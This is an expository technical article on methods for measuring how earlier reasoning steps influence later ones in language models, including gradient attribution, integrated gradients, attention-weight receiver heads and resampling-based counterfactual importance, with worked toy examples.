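# Attributing influence between reasoning steps through a language model's internal activations

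## Reasoning steps, hidden states and the routes of influence between them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. The text of those steps is its reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. Finding out which parts of a trace mattered is an attribution problem, in which researchers estimate how strongly each step affected each later one. One family of methods bases these estimates on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. This work requires open-weight models, whose parameters outsiders can download, and most of the evidence comes from models of about 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on mathematics problems and synthetic lookup tasks.

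A reader of the trace sees only part of the model's work and may misread that part. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who has ten seconds to read a whiteboard and add one word, then forgets everything and starts again. The person might do several sums mentally and write only the last result, or use private abbreviations. The words on the board carry the work forward, but an onlooker would miss the mental sums and could misread the abbreviations.

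Take an invented problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, gives 5 pens away and sells the rest at 2 dollars each; how much money does it take in? A model writes five steps and then answers 62:

- s1: "3 boxes of 12 make 36"
- s2: "perhaps the boxes differ, but the problem says 12 each"
- s3: "5 were given away"
- s4: "36 - 5 = 31"
- s5: "now multiply 31 by 2"

To a reader, s2 looks like a detour, and s4 appears to use the numbers in s1 and s3. Attribution methods try to find such dependencies in the model's computation, and these may differ from the ones a reader infers from the arithmetic.

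### How a transformer writes a trace

Current reasoning models are mostly transformers, the network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns each token position a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector for one position at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer keeps the incoming vector and adds to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the hidden state of token i after layer l is

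$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f the output of a small network that treats each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the newest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle begins again.

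Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. Every attention head computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head compares t's query with the key of every position j up to and including t, and turns the comparisons into weights:

$$w_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{t,j}\, v_j$$

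Here d is the dimension of the key vector. The weights for one position are positive and sum to 1, and the head's output o is the weighted average of the value vectors. A mask gives later positions a weight of zero, so information in this type of transformer never flows backwards through the text.

Information also never flows down through the layers. At layer l, an attention head reads keys and values computed from the hidden states output by layer l−1. The lower layers of later positions therefore cannot use what an earlier position computes in its upper layers, and information can move between positions at most once per layer. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat the model's fixed number of layers as the main limit on what it can work out without writing anything down.

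The software stores keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them all for each new token. At each layer, it computes only the newest token's key and value, as *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens, so the cache is not a private memory separate from the text.

### Splitting a trace into steps

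*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model with 48 layers and 1,920 attention heads, whose traces averaged 4,208 tokens. A trace of that length has about 200,000 hidden states, and each head assigns weights to nearly 9 million pairs of tokens. But the same traces averaged 144 sentences, which make about 10,300 pairs.

Most of this research therefore treats each sentence as a step. Bogdan and colleagues argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning moves. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) split the trace at every pair of consecutive newlines, and at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or a newline. This rule takes little compute but ignores meaning. It leaves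 "3.5" whole because no space follows the point, but applied literally, it makes the "1." at the start of a numbered item a separate step. A long equation without punctuation stays in one piece, however many operations it contains.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) let the user choose which segments of the output to treat as units. They also divide the problem statement into units, so a sentence of the question can receive a score for its influence on a step. In the pen problem, this would matter for s3, which repeats a fact from the question and needs nothing from s1 or s2. A table containing only the written steps would omit s3's dependence on the question.

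### Three routes from one step to another

An earlier step can affect a later one directly. Suppose the model has written "now multiply" and is about to write "31". At the position of "multiply", an attention head can give most of its weight to the "31" in s4 and add that token's value vector to the current hidden state, which raises the probability that the next token is "31". Pan and colleagues describe such heads, which Cabannes and colleagues had named iteration heads. In a counting task, one of these heads attends to "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5".

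The steps in between can also relay the influence. While the model processes s4, attention brings information from s1 into s4's hidden states. A head at s5 that attends to s4 then picks up some of that information, even if no head at s5 attends to s1. As Nikankin and colleagues note, the mask means that a step's activations can hold information only from that step and earlier ones. Pan and colleagues describe work by Brinkmann and colleagues, who trained a small transformer to find paths through trees and found that some token positions served as working memory for partial paths.

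*HybridThinker* (2026) inserts a few special memory tokens after each step and trains the model to compress the step into those tokens' keys and values. The step's own keys and values stay in the cache for only a few more steps. After that, the model can access the step only through the information that the memory tokens and neighbouring steps drew from it. Hidden states can therefore carry a step's content forward when a model is trained to use them this way, but how much ordinary reasoning models rely on the same route is a separate empirical question.

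The remaining route is sampling. A step changes the probabilities of the next tokens, the software samples different tokens, and the rest of the trace changes. If the model had written "so 36 pens at 2 dollars each" instead of s3, the subtraction in s4 might not have appeared.

A sampled token carries much less information than the hidden state behind it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes sampling as a collapse in which the hidden state may represent several plausible continuations, but the written token represents only one and the model loses the rest. This is true of the token and of the last layer's output, which the model never turns into keys and values, but the keys and values from the layers below stay in the cache and later tokens can attend to them. Writing the token also helps the model, because the token enters at the first layer. Once "31" is written, the model can use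 all its layers for the multiplication. Levy and colleagues use this to explain how a trace can support more computation than one cycle allows.

### Replay

Most methods that work on activations begin by replaying a finished trace. The researcher feeds the problem and the trace back into the model with every token fixed, and records hidden states, attention weights and the probability that the model assigns to each token given the text before it. Replay restores the same internal states, apart from small rounding differences, because the queries, keys and values are functions of the token sequence, a point that *Back from the Future* (2026) uses in its treatment of the cache. A single pass covers the whole trace because all the tokens are already known and the model can process them in parallel.

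A common readout is the average log probability of a step's tokens,

$$S(s_j) = \frac{1}{|s_j|} \sum_{t \in s_j} \log P(t \mid \text{all tokens before } t)$$

which Wei and colleagues use. They remove an earlier unit, run the model over what is left, and record how far this number moves for each later unit.

Replay cuts off the sampling route because it keeps the text of later steps fixed. If someone changes s1 to "3 boxes of 12 make 38" and replays the trace, s4 still reads "36 - 5 = 31". The probability of the token "36" will probably fall, and the fall measures an influence of s1 on s4, but the model cannot write "38 - 5 = 33" or go back and correct the mistake. The fixed text can also hide an influence. If s1 is removed, the model can still easily get the "31" in s5 from s4, even though it might never have written s4 in that form without s1.

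Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels at which to look for causal structure in a trace: the internal representations, the distribution of traces the model could have produced, and the single trace it did produce. Replay works at the level of the single trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) object that one trace is one draw from a distribution, and that causal claims about a model's reasoning need the distribution. The single trace is the right object of study for a user who wants to know where a line in a particular answer came from. The objection applies when someone uses scores from that trace to describe how the model generally solves the problem.

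### Sensitivity, observation and intervention

An influence score is an estimate of how much an earlier step affects a later one, under a stated measure. There are three kinds of measure.

Sensitivity measures use a gradient to calculate how much a later step's probability would respond to a very small change in an earlier step. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, differentiate the summed probabilities of the later step's tokens with respect to the input vectors of the earlier step's tokens, and use the size of the resulting gradient as the score. This doesn't require changing anything in the run. But a tiny shift in a vector doesn't correspond to any actual word, and the model's response to it may not predict how the model would respond if the step were removed.

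Observation means recording what happens in an unaltered run, here mainly the attention weights. These take little compute to record, but a large weight shows only where a head read from, and the value vector it read may have made no difference to the output. Bogdan and colleagues say that attention weights need not imply causal links.

In an intervention, the researcher alters the run and compares the outcome with the original. One can block all later tokens from attending to a step (attention suppression), replace hidden states with those from another run (activation patching), or delete the step from the text. These are causal tests, but each shows only the effect of its own alteration. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the phrase "under specified interventions" in its definition of circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers credit with a behaviour, and influence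 scores should carry the same qualification. A model almost never encounters a trace with a missing or blocked step in normal use, so part of the measured effect may come from how unusual the alteration is.

The measures also differ in the routes they cover.

| Measure | What the researcher does | Routes that the score includes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiates a later step's probability during replay | Direct and relay |
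| Attention weight | Records the weight from later to earlier tokens | Direct |
| Attention suppression | Blocks all later tokens from attending to the step during replay | Direct and relay |
| Activation patching | Replaces the step's hidden states during replay | Direct and relay, from the patched layer upwards |
| Removal | Deletes the step and replays the remaining text | Direct and relay |
| Resampling | Deletes the step and lets the model write on from there | Direct, relay and sampling |

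Bogdan and colleagues describe attention suppression as isolating the direct effect of one sentence on another. They call an effect direct if it does not pass through newly written text. But they block every later token from attending to the first sentence, including tokens in the steps between the two, so the score also includes any influence relayed through those steps.

### The influence matrix

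Scores for every pair of an earlier and a later step make up an influence matrix. For the pen problem, suppose that some measure yields these invented values, with a row for each later step:

| Influence on | from s1 | from s2 | from s3 | from s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | 1.00 | | | |
| s3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| s4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | |
| s5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Half of the table is empty because no step can affect an earlier one. Each row adds up to 1, so the scores are shares. For example, 70 per cent of the measured influence on s5 comes from s4. The scores don't measure the total influence on a step. The 1.00 in the top row means only that s2 has a single predecessor. The 0.80 from s1 to s3 is large, even though s3 merely restates the question, because the table has no column for the question. Judged by the bottom row alone, s1 ranks third out of four for influence on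 s5, although the 31 in s5 comes from the 36 in s1 by way of s4.

Published matrices differ in layout and scale. In the code of Nikankin and colleagues, as here, the row is the later step. Wei and colleagues put the earlier unit in the row, so their filled triangle lies above the diagonal. Gradient sizes are never negative and have no natural scale unless divided by their row total. The coefficients that Wei and colleagues fit can be negative, when a unit makes a later one less probable. These differences matter when scores are used to choose which steps to keep, because a threshold of 0.1 means something different for shares than for changes in log probability.

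### Counterfactual importance

To judge a replay-based score, researchers need to compare it with a measure that leaves all three routes of influence open. They usually use the counterfactual importance defined by Bogdan and colleagues, which measures a step's effect on the final answer and doesn't require access to activations.

For a step S in position i, they keep the steps before it and generate 100 continuations, or rollouts, that also keep S. That gives a distribution of final answers, p(A). They then generate 100 rollouts from the point just before S, so that the model writes some other sentence T in its place and carries on to an answer, A′. Often T is S in slightly different words, and such rollouts reveal little about what S contributed. An embedding model, which converts sentences into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, filters them out: only rollouts in which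 the cosine similarity of S and T is below 0.8, the median in the authors' data, count as dissimilar. The importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big], \qquad D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. For example, consider s3 in the pen problem, again with invented counts. Of the 100 rollouts that keep "5 were given away", 95 end in 62 and 5 end in 72, which is the answer if the subtraction is forgotten. Of the 100 rollouts from the point before s3, 50 begin with a dissimilar sentence. Among those 50, 40 end in 62 and 10 end in 72. The importance of s3 is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.05), or about 0.14 with natural logarithms.

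The measure has two main limitations. First, some sentences are almost fully determined by the ones before them. After s1 to s3, nearly every rollout will produce some version of "36 - 5 = 31", leaving few dissimilar replacements to average over. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten remain. Second, a deleted idea can reappear later. The model may drop s3 but mention the five pens two sentences later, so the answer stays the same and s3 looks unimportant. Macar and colleagues, who use the same formula with 100 rollouts per sentence, add a stricter version that counts only rollouts in which nothing similar to the sentence appears at any later point.

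Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The same rollouts can keep one step and replace the next, so 100 per position are enough, but a trace of 144 sentences still needs about 14,400 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 traces from ten mathematics problems, which they chose because the model solved them between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. By contrast, removing one unit at a time and replaying the trace, as Wei and colleagues do, takes about one pass through the model per unit.

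## Measuring influence with gradients

A gradient measures how fast one number changes as each of many others changes. Developers train a network by computing gradients with respect to its parameters, and the same software can compute them with respect to the input. Nikankin and colleagues use gradients to score pairs of steps in mathematics traces from five open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

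### From a replayed trace to a row of scores

During replay, the researchers add up the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a later step. For s5 in the pen problem, "now multiply 31 by 2", invented probabilities of 0.40, 0.60, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 add up to 3.94. (The probability of the whole step would be their product, about 0.23.)

They then differentiate the sum with respect to the input embeddings of an earlier step. An input embedding is the vector that the model looks up for a token before the first layer. If the earlier step has n tokens and each embedding has d components, the result is an n-by-d table of derivatives. The Frobenius norm reduces the table to one number: square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root. The influence score is

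$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\| \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\|_F$$

where P is the probability of token t and E holds the embeddings of the earlier step. With two tokens and two components, derivatives of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 would give √0.15, or about 0.39. Geometrically, the norm is the fastest rate at which the summed probability can change when the step's embeddings move a tiny distance, in whichever direction changes it most.

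The software finds the derivatives in a backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the sum down to the input. One pass yields the derivatives for every earlier token, so it fills the row for s_j in the influence matrix. Nikankin and colleagues set the influence of a step on itself to zero. They score each trace only up to the point where the model can already answer reliably. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, a set of human-annotated mathematics problems, that part averages about 62 steps. Scoring the 1,891 pairs of steps in a 62-step text takes only 61 backward passes.

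### What the derivative passes through

Nikankin and colleagues call their method "activation-based" to distinguish it from a "token-based" variant, in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the text and picks out the steps that matter. The label can mislead because they take the derivative at the input embeddings, below the first layer, rather than at the hidden states above. The chain rule carries the calculation through every layer, so it uses all the hidden states and attention weights from the replay, but the final number doesn't show which of them mattered.

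Gradients have what *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls implementation invariance. This means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. A gradient score at the input therefore describes how the later step's probabilities depend on the earlier step's embeddings, but it can't identify which layer or attention head carried the influence.

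The derivative passes through every layer and position in between, so it includes both direct and relayed influence, and its norm does not separate the two. Like other replay-based scores, it misses the sampling route.

### Near-certain tokens

The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the model turns logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. The derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is

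$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z} = P(1-P)$$

This is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99. If an earlier step moves both logits equally, the near-certain token registers about 25 times less than the uncertain one. The probability has saturated: it is close to its maximum and hardly responds to small changes. Applied to s5, the formula gives:

| Token | now | multiply | 31 | by | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
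| Probability | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| P(1 − P) | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The two opening words account for 89 per cent of the total and "31" for about 5 per cent. Yet "31" is the token that shows s5 using the result of s4, while "now multiply" could easily have been "then times". So the score for this row would mostly reflect how earlier steps affected the wording. This problem is probably common in mathematics, where the result is often nearly certain once the model has written out the calculation.

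Differentiating log probabilities would worsen the problem for such tokens, because the derivative is then 1 − P, which is 50 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. Saturation is a problem for measures based only on very small changes. The removal scores of Wei and colleagues also use log probabilities but involve no derivatives. If removing s4 cut the probability of "31" from 0.97 to 0.30, its log probability would fall by 1.17, which is a large effect.

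### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Two common variants of the plain gradient try to correct for parts of this. In gradient times input, each token's score is the dot product of its embedding e with the gradient of the output F, which for a pair of steps is the summed probability:

$$\text{G}\times\text{I}(e) = e \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e}$$

The plain norm responds to every direction in which an embedding could move, including directions unrelated to the token. The dot product keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the actual embedding. It also has a sign, and it estimates how much F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Because this estimate is a linear extrapolation from the slope at the real input, the dot product, like the norm, is small where the probability has saturated.

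Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, deal with saturation by measuring the slope at many points. The researcher chooses an uninformative baseline x′, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its real value x, and averages the gradient along the way. For component i of the input,

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

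In practice, a sum over J evenly spaced points replaces the integral.

In a toy case, the input is a single number that runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at its real value. As the input rises, the token's logit increases at a constant rate relative to that of a single alternative, taking the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.99. The plain gradient at the real input is only 0.09, and so is gradient times input. The integrated gradient is 0.98, the full rise in probability. In general, the attributions of all components add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that each attribution can be read as a contribution to part of the change in output.

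The accuracy depends on the number of points. In the toy case, five points are enough to give 0.97. But if the probability climbed from almost 0 to almost 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, the same five points would give about 0.06 for a change of nearly 1. Because of completeness, the researcher can check the result by comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual change in F.

The baseline is also a choice. The 2017 paper suggests a vector of zeros for text. Nikankin and colleagues, who tried integrated gradients as an alternative to their main score, use the average of all tokens in the trace, so the result compares a step with a run of average tokens instead of with zeros. Several proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the path and the type of attribution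 in advance.

### Length and sign

The Frobenius norm tends to give longer steps higher scores. If each of a step's n tokens has a gradient of the same size, the norm grows with the square root of n, so a 20-token step scores twice as high as a 5-token step. The later step's length also affects the score, because a longer step adds more probabilities to the sum. Converting each row to shares removes the effect of the later step's length. Nikankin and colleagues use shares to set a cut-off for influence, but they rank the remaining steps by averages of the raw scores, which give more weight to long or uncertain later steps.

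Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, try to correct for length. They use integrated gradients to score how each part of a trace affects the probability of the correct final answer, with the embedding of the padding token as the baseline. Their segments are usually longer than a sentence, because they split the trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". For a segment S of N tokens,

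$$\text{Strength}(S) = \frac{\sum_n |IG(o_n)|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{Consistency}(S) = \frac{\left|\sum_n IG(o_n)\right|}{\sum_n |IG(o_n)|}$$

Four tokens with attributions of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 have a strength of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.25. Dividing by the square root of N only partly corrects for length. When every token has the same absolute attribution, the numerator grows with N, so the strength still grows with the square root of N, as the Frobenius norm does. The segments that Wang and colleagues class as important are longer than average, making up about 33 per cent of segments but 45 per cent of tokens. Some of this difference may reflect real importance, since many of the short segments are thoughts that the model abandoned midway.

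A norm also discards the sign. In the pen problem, s2 raises the possibility that the boxes differ. If this makes the model less likely to write "36 - 5 = 31", s2 has a negative influence on s4, but the norm is positive, just as it would be if s2 supported s4. Wang and colleagues see a reason to ignore the sign when choosing which segments matter, since a wrong attempt may lower the probability of the correct answer and still lead the model to the right approach. They find that opening segments often have negative totals. They keep the sign in their consistency measure, and treat segments as shallow when nearly all their tokens have influence of the same sign. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, start with signed scores but set negative values to zero, because negative influences would cancel out or keep changing sign when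 multiplied along a chain of steps.

The evidence for ignoring the sign is weak. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on selected parts of traces and measured its accuracy on six benchmarks. With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, accuracy averaged 46.1 per cent when they selected individual tokens by absolute attribution, 45.2 per cent when they used signed values, and 45.1 per cent when they chose segments at random. With sampled answers, absolute values and random segments both gave 50.8 per cent, and signed values gave 50.3. Their full method did best in both settings, at 46.9 and 51.7 per cent, but higher accuracy after fine-tuning is only indirect evidence that a score has found the segments that produced an answer.

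As a more direct check, they added the segments of a trace one at a time, sampled 32 answers from the model after each addition, and counted how many were correct. Segments with high strength and moderate consistency increased the share of correct answers more than the others did.

### Small shifts and missing steps

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny shifts, so it can underestimate or overestimate the effect of removing a step. A small shift may not affect the model's use of the "36" in s1, which would give s1 a low score even if deleting it would stop the model from completing the subtraction. A step can also have a steep gradient even though the model could recover its content from somewhere else.

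Integrated gradients are computed along the whole path between the baseline and the real input, so they come closer to comparing the model's output with and without a step. But the points along the path are mixtures of real and baseline embeddings, which the model never saw in training. Even at the baseline, the step's positions remain, filled with padding or average vectors, and later tokens can still attend to them.

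Wang and colleagues nonetheless prefer integrated gradients to masking one segment at a time. They argue that masking an early segment seldom changes the answer as long as the later segments remain. Integrated gradients also keep the later tokens fixed, but the standard form of the method moves all the embeddings along the path together, which weakens the later segments along with the early ones. When the later text is weakened, the model cannot rely on it as fully, so an early segment may receive credit that it would not get if the rest of the trace were intact.

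### Gradients before reasoning models

*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied gradients to written reasoning before models trained specifically to reason were available. The study tested three models of 1.5 to 6 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of four datasets, which covered film reviews, coin flips, school mathematics and common sense. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, with or without explanations. The researchers scored all the text before the answer, including any explanation the model had just written, for its effect on the answer's first token.

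They calculated a gradient norm and gradient times input, each in a plain and a contrastive version. Their norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. To explain why the model wrote one answer and not another, the contrastive version takes the gradient of the gap between the outputs for the chosen answer and an alternative, such as "positive" and "negative". They describe the output as a logit, so its gradient has no factor of P(1 − P). The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which keeps changing even when one of them is close to 1. A similar target would ease the saturation problem for scores between steps, but the researcher would need to pick an alternative for every token of the later step.

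When the models wrote explanations, the relevant words of the question received lower scores than when they answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest a "dilution" effect, in which the gradient is spread over more tokens. If so, raw scores from traces of different lengths are not comparable, and a step with a low score in a long trace may still have mattered. With explanations, the scores also varied less when the question was reworded, with one exception among the models and datasets. These results are weak evidence about successful reasoning, because the largest model solved only 2 of the 50 mathematics problems with explanations and 1 without.

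More recent work studies models that can solve such problems. Nikankin and colleagues keep only traces that end in a correct answer the model rarely reaches without reasoning. Their five models average about 96 to 191 steps per trace on HARP. Recent work also measures influence on every later step rather than on a single answer token, which gives a full matrix instead of a single row.

### Does the choice of gradient method matter?

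Wu and colleagues found that different gradient methods gave substantially different values. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the choice of method changes which steps they keep. On the MATH-500 benchmark, they computed the influence matrix with plain gradients, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with five points along the path. They then passed each matrix to the same selection procedure, which removes steps as long as the model still reaches the right answer and the remaining text stays plausible under the model. They treat a smaller retained set as a sign of better influence scores.

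For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, the average sizes, as a share of the steps they started with, were:

| How steps are ranked | Retained set |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.1% |
| Plain gradient | 27.8% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% |
| Random order | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.6% |

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the three gradient methods perform similarly. They kept the plain gradient for their other experiments because integrated gradients did only slightly better and needed far more computation, with a separate forward and backward pass for every point on the path.

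The differences are small compared with the variation between problems. Only 121 problems passed the filters for this model, and the sizes of the retained sets had standard deviations of about 14 percentage points, so each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gap between gradient times input and random order is 0.8 points, which is smaller than that standard error. A paired comparison on the same problems could detect smaller differences, but these averages alone are not enough to rank the three methods.

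The selection procedure also makes it hard to tell the methods apart. It checks every removal against the model's answers, so it can correct for a poor ranking, and even a random order shrinks the trace to 30 per cent. Two matrices could differ on many pairs of steps and still lead to retained sets of the same size. The test supports using the plain gradient, which takes little compute, to choose which removals to try first, but it doesn't show that the gradient's individual scores are accurate. The test also used only five points on the path and a single baseline for integrated gradients, so it doesn't show how much that method could improve on the plain gradient.

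## Measuring influence with attention weights and by blocking attention

Each attention head has its own attention weights, so a researcher can investigate which heads carried an influence from one step to another, which gradients at the input embeddings don't show. The researcher can record these weights during replay or set chosen ones to zero. Bogdan and colleagues did both to look for what they call thought anchors, steps with an outsized effect on the rest of the trace or on the final answer, and checked both methods against resampling.

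Their main analysis uses the same 20 traces as their resampling. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation produced these traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems from the MATH dataset. They analysed each trace only up to the point where more than 98 per cent of rollouts give the same answer. They repeated the resampling and the attention-weight analysis, but not the blocking experiment, on an 8-billion-parameter distillation built on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models.

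### Plans and calculations under resampling

The researchers had GPT-4o label every sentence by its function so that they could compare kinds of step. Active computation makes up 33 per cent of the sentences, fact retrieval 20 per cent, plan generation about 16 per cent, and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, 14 per cent. The other labels are problem setup, result consolidation, self-checking and final answer. In the pen problem, s2 would probably count as uncertainty management, s3 as fact retrieval and s4 as computation.

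Which kind of sentence matters most depends on how one measures importance. An older approach interrupts the model after a sentence, forces it to answer, and compares its answers with those it gives when interrupted just before the sentence. Computation sentences matter most by this measure. Counterfactual importance lets the model continue reasoning instead, and it ranks planning and uncertainty management above computation and fact retrieval. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

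These results are compatible. A model that has to answer before doing a calculation will often get it wrong, so the forced-answer measure gives the calculation a high score. But if an earlier plan made that calculation almost inevitable, the model will write it again after a researcher deletes it, so the measure based on deletion gives the plan the higher score. Replacements for planning and uncertainty sentences also differed in meaning from the originals more often than replacements for computations did.

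To test scores for pairs of steps, Bogdan and colleagues needed a resampling measure for pairs as well. They compare how often a later sentence appears in rollouts that keep an earlier one and in rollouts that replace it with something dissimilar:

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S_j) = P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ replaced})$$

A sentence counts as appearing in a rollout if some sentence there has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. In a problem about the digits printed in the page numbers of a 488-page book, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The measure can also be negative. A sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

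### From attention weights to receiver heads

An average trace yields about 17 billion attention weights across the model's 1,920 heads. For each head h, the researchers average the weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences:

$$A^h_{j,i} = \frac{1}{|s_j|\,|s_i|} \sum_{t \in s_j} \sum_{u \in s_i} w^h_{t,u}$$

This gives every head its own step-to-step matrix, with a row for each later step. They then average each column, using only later steps at least four sentences away:

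$$v^h_i = \text{mean of } A^h_{j,i} \text{ over all } j \ge i+4$$

Without that gap, the tendency of heads to attend to nearby text would affect the result more. The number v is called a vertical-attention score because a step that many later steps attend to appears as a vertical stripe in the matrix.

Averaging over the earlier step's tokens tends to favour short steps. If every later token gives half its attention weight to a single number in the earlier step, the score is 0.05 if that step has ten tokens and 0.025 if it has twenty. The gradient norm of Nikankin and colleagues tends to favour long steps, so the two scores could rank the same steps differently because of length alone.

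To find heads that concentrate on a few steps, Bogdan and colleagues calculate the kurtosis of each head's vertical-attention scores over the n steps of a trace:

$$K^h = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v^h_i - \bar v^h)^4}{\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v^h_i - \bar v^h)^2\right]^2}$$

The fourth power gives a few extreme scores a lot of weight. In a trace of 50 steps, the kurtosis is 48 if one step receives all of a head's long-range attention, 8.1 if five steps share it equally, and 1 if 25 do. Heads with high average kurtosis across traces are called receiver heads. A step's receiver-head score is its vertical-attention score averaged over these heads.

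Kurtosis doesn't depend on how much attention a head gives to distant steps, or on whether the step it favours contains anything useful. A head that gives 99 per cent of its weight to the latest few words can still rank as a receiver head if the remaining 1 per cent goes mostly to one distant step. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of distilled DeepSeek models, reports attention sinks, positions that attract large weights more or less regardless of their content. A head with a sink in the middle of the trace would also have high kurtosis.

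No natural cut-off separates receiver heads from other heads. Bogdan and colleagues use the top 16 heads to compare kinds of sentence in the 14-billion-parameter model, the top 32 in their case study, and the top 64 to compare the scores with resampling. They also use 64 for the smaller model, because this made the differences between kinds of sentence more pronounced.

### Are they a consistent group of heads?

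Whether a head has high kurtosis depends largely on the head rather than on the particular problems. The researchers calculated each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67. Which heads narrow their attention most still varies from trace to trace.

The top 16 heads also tend to favour the same steps, with an average correlation of 0.60 between the vertical-attention scores of two such heads. But the average for heads chosen at random is 0.45, so much of the agreement comes from something that heads in general share. Position in the trace is a likely cause. A late step receives attention only from tokens that come after it, and because a head's weights sum to 1, those tokens spread them over more predecessors. The researchers call this dilution, and it lowers the scores of late steps. Proximity raises the scores of late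 steps, because the steps that follow them are all nearby. In a trace of 120 sentences, every step that follows sentence 100 is within about 20 sentences of it, whereas steps that follow sentence 20 can be about 100 away. There is no reason for the two effects to cancel out. The researchers say that exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidates their findings, but their only correction for it is to leave out close pairs.

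Receiver heads are more common in later layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, but the 8-billion-parameter model shows no such trend. The evidence that training for reasoning produces the behaviour also comes only from the larger model. When the researchers replayed the traces through its base model, Qwen-14B, they found that the most attended steps received about 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. They found no such difference for the Llama-based model, and they call the conclusion somewhat tenuous.

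### Do receiver heads pick out the steps that matter?

Receiver heads attend most to planning, uncertainty management and self-checking sentences, and very little to computations. This matches the resampling results for planning and uncertainty management, but less so for self-checking sentences, whose counterfactual importance is comparatively low. A later step may attend to "let me verify this" even when the check rarely changes the answer.

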